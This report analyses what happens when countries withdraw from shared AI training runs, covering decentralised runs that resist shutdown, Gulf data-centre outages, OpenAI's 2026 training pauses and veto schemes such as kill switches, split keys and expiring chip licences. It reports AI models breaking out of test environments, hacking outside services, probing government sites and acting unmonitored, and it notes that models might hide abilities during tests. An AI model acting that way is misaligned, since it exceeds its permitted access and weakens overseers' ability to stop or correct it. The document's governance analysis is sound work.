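Covenant-72B used slightly more than half the computation of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 and LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6, although the two models trained on different text. The earlier internet-trained models scored much lower, with INTELLECT-1 at 32.7 and Consilience at 24.2. Internet-based training has therefore improved quickly, but by this measure its largest model in early 2026 was about as good as a commercial model from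 2023.

The gap in hardware is larger. If each of the 20 participants in a full Covenant-72B round had the minimum eight chips, they had 160 in total. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips to train Llama 3 405B in 2024, and its fault-tolerance test in 2026 used about 600 times as many chips as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B's B200 chips are newer and faster, though. Pluralis-8B had even less computing power. Judging by its speed and efficiency figures, its machines together could do about 40,000 trillion operations a second, roughly as many as 40 H100s.

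Internet-based runs are a limited guide to a project between governments, which would have a few very large sites instead of many small ones. When one participant left Covenant-72B, it removed about 6% of the average round, and a replacement was often available soon. If five countries each supplied a fifth of a frontier run, one withdrawal would remove 20% at once, and no internet participant could replace it. The method of merging the sites' work would be much the same, however.

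### Distributed and decentralised runs

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training by companies from decentralised training by communities, because governments can influence them in different ways. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates machines in several distant places. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the machines and no central entity coordinates them. They classify GPT-4.5 as distributed and INTELLECT-1 as decentralised. Grok 3 fits neither category because xAI trained it in one place.

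INTELLECT-1 was not fully decentralised by the strict definition. It relied on its master store, Prime Intellect approved the contributors, and a commercial service, Tailscale, provided the private network that connected the machines. According to Kryś and colleagues, a run can have a centre either because a single server merges the model or because an organisation assigns the work and manages the machines. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet achieved full decentralisation. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B came later and allowed much more open participation, but both still had a centre of some kind.

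This distinction is a better guide to the effect of a withdrawal than the number of countries. If a run has a central coordinator, the government with authority over that coordinator is in as strong a position as a developer's home government. An international project with one joint operator would be distributed in this sense, even if every site belonged to a different government. No single government can stop a run that has no centre, and Kryś and colleagues warn that such a run might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

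### The No-Off Problem

Long's "No-Off Problem" concerns this last type of run. In an ordinary data centre, a few people can order staff to cut the power or isolate the machines. Long imagines a model owned collectively by thousands of participants that has become capable enough to influence people. It could attract new machines to replace any that left. Participants would earn money if the model succeeded, so they would be reluctant to leave, and the model could recover from departures unless outsiders turned down the chance to profit.

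The Covenant-72B run partly supports Long's point about incentives. Its payments attracted replacements when participants left, as the designers intended. But nobody was trying to shut the run down, and participants might behave differently if a government made taking part a crime.

Long also describes an emergency way to stop such a run from outside. Opponents could join it and deliberately submit bad updates until the model became useless. This would work best if the network only spot-checked contributions and kept the deposits of anyone it caught cheating, since a government could afford to lose them. It would fail if the network could verify every contribution with little computation. The only remaining option might then be to disrupt the physical communication links.

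Covenant-72B's defences show that sabotage may already be difficult. The validator rejects updates that don't improve the model, and the software scales each accepted update relative to the median size so that no participant can dominate the merge with a very large one. A hostile government would have to get past these checks repeatedly or control many of the participants. Lidin and colleagues built the defences against dishonest contributors, but the defences would work equally well against a state trying to stop a dangerous run.

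Long considers the No-Off Problem the most serious long-term risk of this kind of training, but he argues that collective training would make frontier AI safer overall. Everyone could see the data and the training method, which would make it harder to hide harmful behaviour in a model. Participants would govern changes to the model together, so no company or state could redirect it alone. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model instead of depending on foreign ones. Developers would have less reason to race if cooperating gave them a better model than competing.

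These are reasons to think a collectively trained model would be less likely to need stopping, but they do not make it easier to stop. Shared governance could include a vote to shut the run down, though Long does not describe a procedure for one, and without a centre nobody could force a dissenting minority to obey it. The argument about racing depends on collective runs becoming larger than those of any company. Long thinks payments could make this happen, as they did for Bitcoin, whose miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. He compares this with 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. But training machines need to communicate with one another, which Bitcoin miners hardly do. Internet-based runs still use hundreds of chips at most, so the No-Off Problem does not yet apply to frontier training.

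### The Bristol and GENCI project

Governments and public institutions have begun to plan shared training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a collaboration between the University of Bristol and GENCI, France's national agency for high-performance computing. It will work on distributed and federated training, in which each computing centre contributes to a shared model while keeping control of its own data and equipment. The article reports no completed run. It also mentions the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which supercomputing centres from several countries, including the United States, pool expertise and infrastructure to build very large scientific models.

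In ordinary federated training, each site trains a copy of the model on data that never leaves the site. It sends only its updates to a central server, which merges them with the other sites' updates and returns the result. If the British and French partners use this arrangement, either could leave without stopping the other. Suppose the British site trains on hospital records and then withdraws. The French site would still have the latest merged model, including whatever the model had learned from the British records, but could not train it further on them. The British site would have the same model and could continue alone, which would split the run.

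A departing partner could therefore fully withhold only its private data. Without that data, the finished model could be worse at tasks that depend on it, but the others could still train. The location of the merging server would matter little with two partners, since the one remaining site would have nothing to merge. With three or more, the others' ability to continue together could depend on where the server is.

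Public supercomputers are already large enough for such projects to matter. Germany's Jupiter has 24,000 chips, about 150 times as many as a full Covenant-72B round used. The cross-border run on Frontier, LUMI and Snellius, described earlier, used only a small part of the capacity of such machines.

### Whether a government has withdrawn a site

None of the reports on these runs describes a government withdrawing a site partway through. Meta's records, the most detailed on causes, list 678 unexpected interruptions on 32,000 chips. Most came from hardware faults such as bad memory, 42 from maintenance of the host machines, 36 from network switches or cables, and none from a government order. The contributors to INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B left for their own reasons or because their machines failed.

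The departures also differed from a national withdrawal because most machines left the internet-based runs one or a few at a time, while the operators' own equipment stayed. INTELLECT-1's loss of 4 of its 12 machines was the closest in size to a national withdrawal, and it was the departure that forced the run to go back to a checkpoint.

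## Cases in which data centres were cut off or training was paused

The closest real cases to a government withdrawing its site are data centres that lost power for other reasons and companies that paused their own training. In 2026, Iranian attacks disabled Amazon data centres in two Gulf countries, and OpenAI twice paused the training of its most advanced models. Neither case involved a country leaving a joint run, but the attacks are evidence of how completely a country's machines can drop out, and the pauses are evidence of what a central operator can do that a single host cannot.

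### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider, divides its data centres into regions, including one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, explains that each region has at least three "availability zones". The zones are far enough apart that a local fire or power cut should affect only one, but all lie within 100 kilometres of one another.

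On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, an attack started a fire in mec1-az2, one of AWS's zones in the UAE. According to the AWS statement quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department shut off the building's power and the generators. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

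This is probably the closest documented case to local authorities switching off a large data centre completely. Backup generators can keep a site running through a power cut, but officials inside the building can switch those off too. The firefighters were protecting the building, though, and AWS had good reason to cooperate, so the case doesn't show how an operator would respond to an order it opposed.

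AWS's estimate of the recovery time grew from hours to months, as the table shows.

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours to restore connections | – |
| Shortly afterwards | At least a day | One zone damaged |
| April | Several months | Second zone disrupted, whole region offline |
| Mid-September | One zone's data lost for good, work continuing on the other two | All data held only in Bahrain lost for good |

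The April estimate for the UAE comes from Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026), which reported 37 services still disrupted there. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that AWS had not restored Bahrain or parts of the UAE and would not give another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

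In the earlier example of a 100-day run that lost a fifth of its speed, the other sites would have finished months before this one came back. Damage on this scale therefore has the same effect as a permanent withdrawal. A government that only cut the power could bring its site back much sooner, because the buildings would be intact.

### Losing every copy in one country

The March attacks disabled two of the three UAE zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this made the usual recovery plans fail, because they rely on the zones backing one another up. Chan quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that Amazon can lose one data centre with little effect because others in the zone take over its work, but that if several fail together, the rest may not have enough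 capacity. AWS also lists the third UAE zone as affected, perhaps because all three depend on shared infrastructure.

In March, a drone landed near a data centre in AWS's Bahrain region and damaged it. In April, the loss of a second zone took the whole region offline. AWS announced in September that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain, because the damage was more than its spare copies could withstand (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

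Most customers had already moved by then. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes AWS as saying that customers had restored backups in other regions or copied whatever data they could still reach. Within days of the first attack, AWS had advised them to recover in another region, ideally in Europe. Customers were responsible for keeping their own backups outside the region, so those who had none and could not copy their data in time lost it.

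A developer that had stored checkpoints only in Bahrain, with one in every zone, would also have lost all of them, although it would probably have had time to send a copy abroad in the weeks between the March and April attacks. The Gulf governments were not trying to keep data in the country when customers moved theirs out, but partners in a joint run might face a government that is.

The damage did not spread to AWS's customers elsewhere. Chan contrasts the strikes with earlier AWS failures, in which faulty software caused outages around the world. The strikes destroyed buildings, but AWS's management and its systems in other regions kept working. A joint run would be in a similar position if it lost a site but kept its coordinator, while losing the coordinator would be more like one of the software failures.

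The Gulf case supports the claim that a run can survive if its training state is stored abroad, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly the run could return to full speed. AWS's customers were mostly running websites, business software and public services, which can move to ordinary servers in another region. Replacing a fifth of the computing power in a frontier training run would take tens of thousands of idle AI chips.

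### How the Gulf states have responded

EnterpriseAM, citing Reuters, reports that the UAE is reconsidering the layout of a 5-gigawatt AI campus led by the Emirati technology company G42. The country may spread the data centres across different places instead of concentrating them, but it has not settled the plan. Spreading them out would make them harder for Iran to destroy, but the Emirati government would still control all of them, so the new layout would not protect a partner against a withdrawal.

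OpenAI was expected to take 20% of the UAE campus, but it had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. If OpenAI did take the space and used it for training, the UAE would host about a gigawatt of an American company's computing power.

Iran has also threatened countries that host such sites. In October, its parliament's speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments in the region to give no money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies, or face enforcement. A host could therefore withdraw out of fear of another country, even if it had no objection to the training. There is little sign of that so far. According to EnterpriseAM, work on more than $100 billion of AI construction in the Gulf has continued without a broad stoppage, though insurance has become much more expensive.

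### Legal powers to cut the supply

In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which covers new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more, including most large AI data centres. When the state is so short of electricity that the grid operator has to disconnect customers, utilities must be able to cut off these large users too. To avoid reaching that point, the grid operator can tell large customers with backup generators to switch to them or to use less power.

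This power is designed to protect the grid, so it is poorly suited to stopping a training run. It applies only in an electricity emergency and ends when the emergency does. It also lets a data centre keep computing on its own generators, whereas the firefighters in the UAE shut the generators off. If a site in a joint run lost power for an afternoon under such a law, it could rejoin later. Texas also can't use the law to target a company for the model it is training.

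The British amendment described earlier, NC12, would go much further by letting ministers act on the danger from AI itself, but it is only a proposal. Both the Texas law and the amendment are limited to their own territory, so even a government that used its powers fully could remove only its own site.

### OpenAI's first pause, in July and August 2026

When OpenAI paused training, it controlled every machine involved because the work was its own. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

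OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped any run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way of running code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

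OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Meanwhile, the company continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to test whether the new safeguards worked. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

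OpenAI stopped the types of work it considered risky, wherever they were running, and let other work continue. A host country that cut the power would stop everything in its data centres, including work it had no objection to, and would not affect the same risky work abroad. In reinforcement learning, an operator can stop the learning everywhere by stopping the generation of answers everywhere, but a country that hosted some of the rollout workers could remove only its share of the answers.

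A run that its operator stops completely for two weeks finishes two weeks late, whenever the stop happens and wherever the chips are. By the earlier delay formula, a country that left the 100-day run permanently on day 40 would cause the same delay if it had been supplying about 19% of the run's speed. If it left on day 90, it would need to have been supplying about 58%.

After its pause, OpenAI resumed training with closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. It estimates that this monitoring takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the activity being monitored. If generating answers takes 90% of the time in each round of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI added no chips, each round would take about 18% longer, reducing the run's speed by about 15%.

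For future runs, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That allows about an hour between detection and the pause. A host government would normally take longer, since it would first have to learn about the problem from the operator.

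### The second pause, in September

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. The company also expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

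Before restarting training, OpenAI instructed teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Reports differ on when this pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which puts the start at about 20 September. The Associated Press reports that the company decided on the pause on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, which would make the pause about six days long. Both could be right if OpenAI stopped some of the work first and widened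 the pause later.

The pauses are evidence that a developer can stop and restart its most advanced training within weeks, but neither tests what happens when a country withdraws its site without warning. OpenAI chose when to pause and kept its staff and equipment, so it could save its training state first. The company attributes the length of the pauses to security work, and nothing in its accounts suggests that it had to rebuild a lost part of a model. It does not say how many sites or countries were involved.

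OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

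In November, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. A host country could not impose a similar condition on a whole run by switching off its own site, because the other sites could continue without meeting it.

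## Proposals that would let one country stop the whole run

A host country can control its partners' machines only if the partners agree beforehand. Several proposals would give it that control, either through a switch that can stop the other countries' machines or through a rule that the machines run only while every country consents.

### A kill switch for every founding country

The most concrete plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), describes a joint project between governments to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Its structure and its name, "Intelsat for AGI", come from Intelsat, which a group of governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

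The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to do frontier training outside the project. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

The switches are a defence against the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI. The voting rules would give the other members little protection. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Pausing a training run is not listed as a major decision,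 so the United States could keep a run going against the wishes of all its partners unless the project's safety policy provided for pauses. Members would adopt that policy by a two-thirds vote.

A switch that worked at every site would stop the run however it was laid out, because a full replica is useless without working chips. Each founder would have a real veto if any one leader could use the switch alone, but Forethought doesn't say whether one could. If a leader needed three colleagues to agree, stopping the run would take four leaders.

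Even after the chips were stopped, anyone with a recent checkpoint and enough other chips could still restart the run. The United States hosts far more AI chips than any other founder, so it could find replacements most easily. The kill switches would therefore be weakest against the country they are supposed to restrain, unless that country were also prevented from using the saved weights. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing control of the key among the founders.

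Neither safeguard is worked out in detail. The plan includes a draft treaty that sets out voting shares, chip locations and the benefits of membership, but the treaty mentions neither the kill switches nor the encryption. Forethought describes the whole note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

### Destroying only one's own chips

Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a footnote, it suggests a milder version, which it credits to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder could destroy its own share of the chips if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

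This version lets each founder slow the run in proportion to its share of the chips. Suppose the United States owned half the chips and the other eight founders owned 6.25% each. If one of the eight destroyed its chips on day 40 of the 100-day run used in the earlier examples, the run would finish 4 days late. Four of them together could delay it by 20 days, and all eight by 60. Even all eight could not stop it, because the remaining sites would still have replicas and chips.

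Destroying chips is also permanent and expensive, so a government could do it only once and would be unlikely to do it over a worry that a two-week pause might settle. The threat makes more sense after training has finished. The number of chips limits how many copies of a model can run at once, so if the United States seized the project, its partners could destroy chips to halve the number of copies it could run there. This would hurt the country that broke the agreement, but it would not give the partners a veto over training.

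The milder version would become a veto if the project divided the model between countries and forbade spare copies, so that each founder's chips held a part nobody else had. But then an accident could do as much damage as a withdrawal. For example, a project that had kept its only copy of some layers in Amazon's Bahrain data centres would have lost the use of the whole model. The members would also have to be sure that no partner was secretly keeping a full checkpoint.

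### Dividing a key between countries

Forethought suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for the encrypted weights. This method splits a key into *n* shares, any *k* of which are enough to recover it. Fewer than *k* shares reveal nothing about the key.

The simplest case has three countries, any two of which can recover the key. Suppose the key is 42. The software picks another number at random, say 7, and draws the line *y* = 42 + 7*x*. The first country gets the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 49. The second gets 56, the height at *x* = 2, and the third gets 63, the height at *x* = 3. Any two points determine a line, so any two countries can redraw it and read off the key at *x* = 0. A country that knows only its own point can't work out the key, because it could draw a line through that point to any key.

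To require *k* shares, the software uses a curve with *k* − 1 random numbers:

$$y = S + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1}$$

Here *S* is the key and the *a*'s are the random numbers. It takes *k* points to determine the curve. Real systems also replace each result with its remainder after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives no hint of the key.

If decryption takes *k* of *n* countries, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing. Forethought would require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block decryption but no single founder could. The United States would need five partners to read the weights.

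A divided key also would not let the founders control whether training continued, only who could load the model. Once six countries have combined their shares, the complete key exists in one place, and whoever has it no longer needs their consent. One possible way to control training is to use chips that need repeated authorization to keep running.

### Licences that expire

In April 2025, three linked reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, described how chips could do this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what passes in and out. They call this system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The second processor could stop the chip from running unless the chip had a current licence, a digitally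 signed permission to run for a limited time.

To renew a licence, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authorities. They sign a message that contains the number and the length of the new licence. The chip checks the signatures against the authorities' public keys, which were installed at the factory. If they match, the chip keeps working until the new licence runs out. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence.

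A chip with an expiring licence stops unless the licence is renewed, without needing a command. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to shut down. Blocking messages would also block renewals, so the chip would still stop.

A country's power to stop the run depends on whose signatures the chips require. If a chip accepts a licence from any one of five governments, all five must refuse before it stops. If it needs all five, any one government can stop it by refusing. The same hardware can run either rule. A licence also applies wherever the chip is, so a country with no data centre could have a veto over the whole run, and a country hosting a fifth of the chips might not have one.

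A project could require such approval for each large training run instead of for all use of the chips. The idea is older than flexHEGs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares several versions of it to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, under which no one can act alone. If the governments signed only once, before training began, a country that became alarmed in the third week could no longer withhold its approval. Repeated approval, for example every ten days, would let it stop the run partway through.

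How quickly a refusal stops the run depends on how long each licence lasts. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG processors might need updated software every three months. If the chips received a 90-day licence on day 39 of the 100-day run and a government refused to renew it on day 40, the run would still finish on schedule, with 29 days left on the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which describes off-switches built into the chip's own circuits, suggests licences that last for days, long enough to restore a broken connection. If licences lasted a week and the chips renewed them every day, a refusal would stop the run in six to seven days, much slower than the hour or so that OpenAI allows itself between an alert and a pause.

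Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. If all the chips slowed down like this on day 40, the remaining 60 days of work would take more than 16 years, so the run would effectively stop. Unlike destroying the chips, this would let the government sign a new licence later, and training could then resume from a checkpoint.

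### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built a system that gives several countries joint control of a training run. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI in April 2026 and rated each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Multiparty approval of training runs received the lowest rating, because no prototype exists. Its designers have not settled who would look after the keys, how the signatories would be chosen or what should happen when one does not respond. Ansari rated off-switches built into chips one step higher, as still requiring research and development.

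Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip leaves the factory with secret keys fused into it, starts up only with firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed, and can prove to a remote computer what it is running. According to Ansari, these protections did not yet cover work spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Intel's On Demand service, which unlocks extra processor features after a customer pays, is a commercial product similar to the licence.

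Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think modified firmware could bring basic licences to existing chips by making them require periodic authorisation, though this would need the chip designers' help and be less secure than new hardware. They estimate that if manufacturers built the mechanism into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. A government negotiating a joint run before then would have to rely on improvised controls, such as inspectors at its partners' sites.

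### What a veto costs in reliability

Any rule that lets one country stop a run by being absent also lets one accident stop it. Suppose five countries take part and each one's site is available 99% of the time. If the failures are independent and the run needs all five, the chance that it can proceed at any moment is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. If any four are enough, the run can also proceed when exactly one is missing:

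$$0.99^5 + 5 \times 0.99^4 \times 0.01 \approx 99.9\%$$

The table extends the calculation to other rules, including the nine founders in Forethought's plan.

| Countries needed | Countries that must refuse to stop the run | Time the run can proceed | Idle time in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 95.1% | 4.9 days |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 99.9% | 2.4 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.999% | 1.4 minutes |
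| 9 of 9 | 1 | 91.4% | 8.6 days |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | Over 99.999% | 10 seconds |

Requiring consent from four of five countries instead of all five saves almost five days in a 100-day run, but it removes each country's individual veto. A project could try to keep both the time savings and the veto by counting silence as consent and stopping only when it received an explicit refusal, but the refusal might never get through.

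The assumption that failures are independent makes the looser rules look more reliable than they are. If two of the five countries shared a region, a cable or an enemy, they could drop out together, as two of Amazon's zones in the United Arab Emirates did. A four-of-five rule could then fail far more often than estimated in the table.

Vetoes enforced through licences would reduce reliability much less than the table implies. The 95.1% applies when every site has to be working at every moment, as in a run whose sites all have to take part in each merge. With week-long licences renewed daily, a government's signing office could be out of contact for up to six days without any chips stopping. In exchange, a veto would take about a week to stop the run.

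Longer licences don't help if a country loses its key for good. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the key to the results. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the system needed all three parts so that no two trustees could work out the result together. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could ever read the votes. The association had to hold the election again, as heise online's *Key gone* reports, and switched to a system that needs only two of the three keys, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results*.

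The association could repeat its election within weeks, but repeating a frontier training run could cost billions of dollars. If a project needed keys from all five member countries to decrypt its only copy of the weights, and each country had a 1% chance of permanently losing its key, the project would have a 4.9% chance of losing the model. If any four of the five keys were enough, the chance would be 0.1%. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping several encrypted backups of each licensing key in different places. For a national veto to work, the country would have to control all the backups of its key. Otherwise, a partner could sign on its behalf.

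### Governments that use a veto to bargain

A country with a veto could use it to demand something unrelated to safety, such as money, chips or a larger share of the votes. Economists call this hold-up. Aarne and Petrie (2025) treat it as a serious problem in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In their basic design, a small group of governments, called approvers, must all sign each new set of rules for the chips. The rules expire after a fixed period, and every chip locks if the approvers can't agree on the next set. Each approver could therefore demand concessions in exchange for its signature.

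Their remedy is to let a majority of approvers extend the existing rules. This prevents one country from shutting everything down, but it also removes that country's power to stop a run. The country can only block new rules, including restrictions its partners might want after seeing what a half-trained model can do. Aarne and Petrie point out that when every approver must agree to a restriction, the system is only as cautious as its most risk-tolerant member. A single country's veto therefore favours stopping if permission expires by default, and continuing if the old permission carries over by default. A government negotiating for a veto should care at least as much about the default as about the number of signatures required.

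Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto and accepting the bargaining that comes with it. The argument is that advanced AI affects everyone, so its development should need the consent of all the major stakeholders. This would be more practical if the veto covered only chips for research and development, while chips that serve users fell back on a basic set of permissions. Hospitals and banks would then keep their AI services during a dispute about training. But the fallback permissions would be technically very difficult to build into early versions.

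A similar proposal would give each bloc of countries the ability to disable much of the others' AI computing capacity. Aarne and Petrie expect the blocs to use this ability rarely. Its purpose would be to give countries that are behind in AI the bargaining power to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

A voting rule can also fall between a veto for everyone and a veto for no one. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical paper about controlling AI agents after their release, measures the support for a decision by

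$$\Phi = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{w_i}\right)^2$$

where *w* is the weight that each supporter can put behind it. It measures opposition the same way. The decision goes through if support reaches a quorum and exceeds opposition by a set margin. Because of the square roots, broad support counts for more than concentrated support. One country with a weight of 16 scores 16, while four countries with a weight of 4 each score 64.

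If five countries each have a weight of 1, the formula gives unanimous support a score of 25. If one country objects, support falls to 16 and opposition is 1, a margin of 15. That objection would block the run if the required margin were 20. If it were 10, blocking the run would take two objectors, because three supporters score 9 and two opponents score 4, a margin of 5. The partners could adjust how much opposition stops a run by changing the required margin, though nobody has tried this on a real project.

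### Power in the hands of whoever controls the switch

A system that can stop every AI chip in a project could also let whoever runs it switch off a rival's research, or threaten to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a central authority, either a national regulator or a treaty body, set limits on computation and issue the licences. According to the paper, the authority could pause even chips already in use. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, because many states would not accept one authority having that much power over their computing capacity. Some proposals would share the authority among several countries, but Ansari found none worked out in detail.

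Requiring several governments' signatures would prevent one country from abusing the rules alone, but if every signature is necessary, any signatory can shut the system down. Aarne and Petrie also suggest putting the mechanism only on specialised AI chips, never on people's own devices, and always exempting small amounts of computing from the rules if engineers can make that work.

The danger of concentrated power is also the main argument for a veto. Without one, Forethought's project would give the United States half the sites and a majority of the votes over what might become the world's most powerful technology. Whether a veto is worth its risks depends on whether a leading country is more likely to abuse a joint project than a minor partner is to abuse its power to block one. No joint project of this kind has run, so the evidence does not settle that question.

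To use a veto sensibly, a government would also need to know how large the run was, what the model could do and what tests it had passed. The developer and the other hosts would want to keep these details secret. Petrie and colleagues designed flexHEGs partly to address this problem. The processor could certify a single fact, such as the total computation used, without revealing the training method. Certifying that a model is safe would be much harder, because a developer might train it to hide its abilities during tests.

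### Copies and chips outside the scheme

Licensing affects only chips that require a licence. Older chips would remain in use for years, and a government that made its own chips could leave the mechanism out of new ones. Aarne and Petrie think such a change would be gradual enough for others to react, and note that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. They also propose tracking chips from the factory and having intelligence agencies look for undeclared ones. The scheme would not cover an internet-based run with thousands of volunteers, the case behind the No-Off Problem, unless most of the volunteers' chips required licences.

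Licensing can still be useful if it covers only some of the chips. Suppose licensed chips provided 80% of a 100-day run's speed and the partners could continue only on the other 20%. If one country's refusal stopped the licensed chips on day 40, the run would finish 240 days late, compared with 15 days late if that country had only withdrawn a site providing 20% of the speed.

Copies of the model are a more serious gap, because one copy outside the scheme is enough to restart the run on whatever chips are available. Petrie and colleagues propose that processors encrypt the weights before sending them off a chip, so that only other approved chips could load them. The encryption would have to start at the beginning of the run, because a veto added halfway through would not affect checkpoints that the partners had already saved elsewhere.

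The partners might also leave the agreement altogether. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs to work out when leaving would pay. They set the value of cooperating at 1, the value of winning an AI race at *U* and the value of losing it, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement goes on to win, neither bloc gains by breaking it as long as

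$$U(1-c)\,p < 1$$

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc gains by breaking the agreement first only if it has more than about a 74% chance of winning. This result depends heavily on assuming that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. If defeat were less bad, breaking the agreement would be more attractive.

The same model counts against relying on locked chips alone. If one bloc secretly found a way around the locks, its rival might need a long time to unlock its own chips, and the first bloc could build a lead. If both blocs instead inspected each other and could stop complying at any time, the rival could respond as soon as it detected a breach. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on rules built into the chips.

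### Gathering chips where inspectors can watch them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, takes nearly the opposite approach to Forethought. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Forethought's draft treaty would let members train models with up to 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

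Under MIRI's limits, the frontier runs that a multi-country project would presumably want to do would be illegal from the start. Smaller shared runs could continue under supervision. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations and Covenant-72B about 5 × 10²³, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of text, so both would have needed approval.

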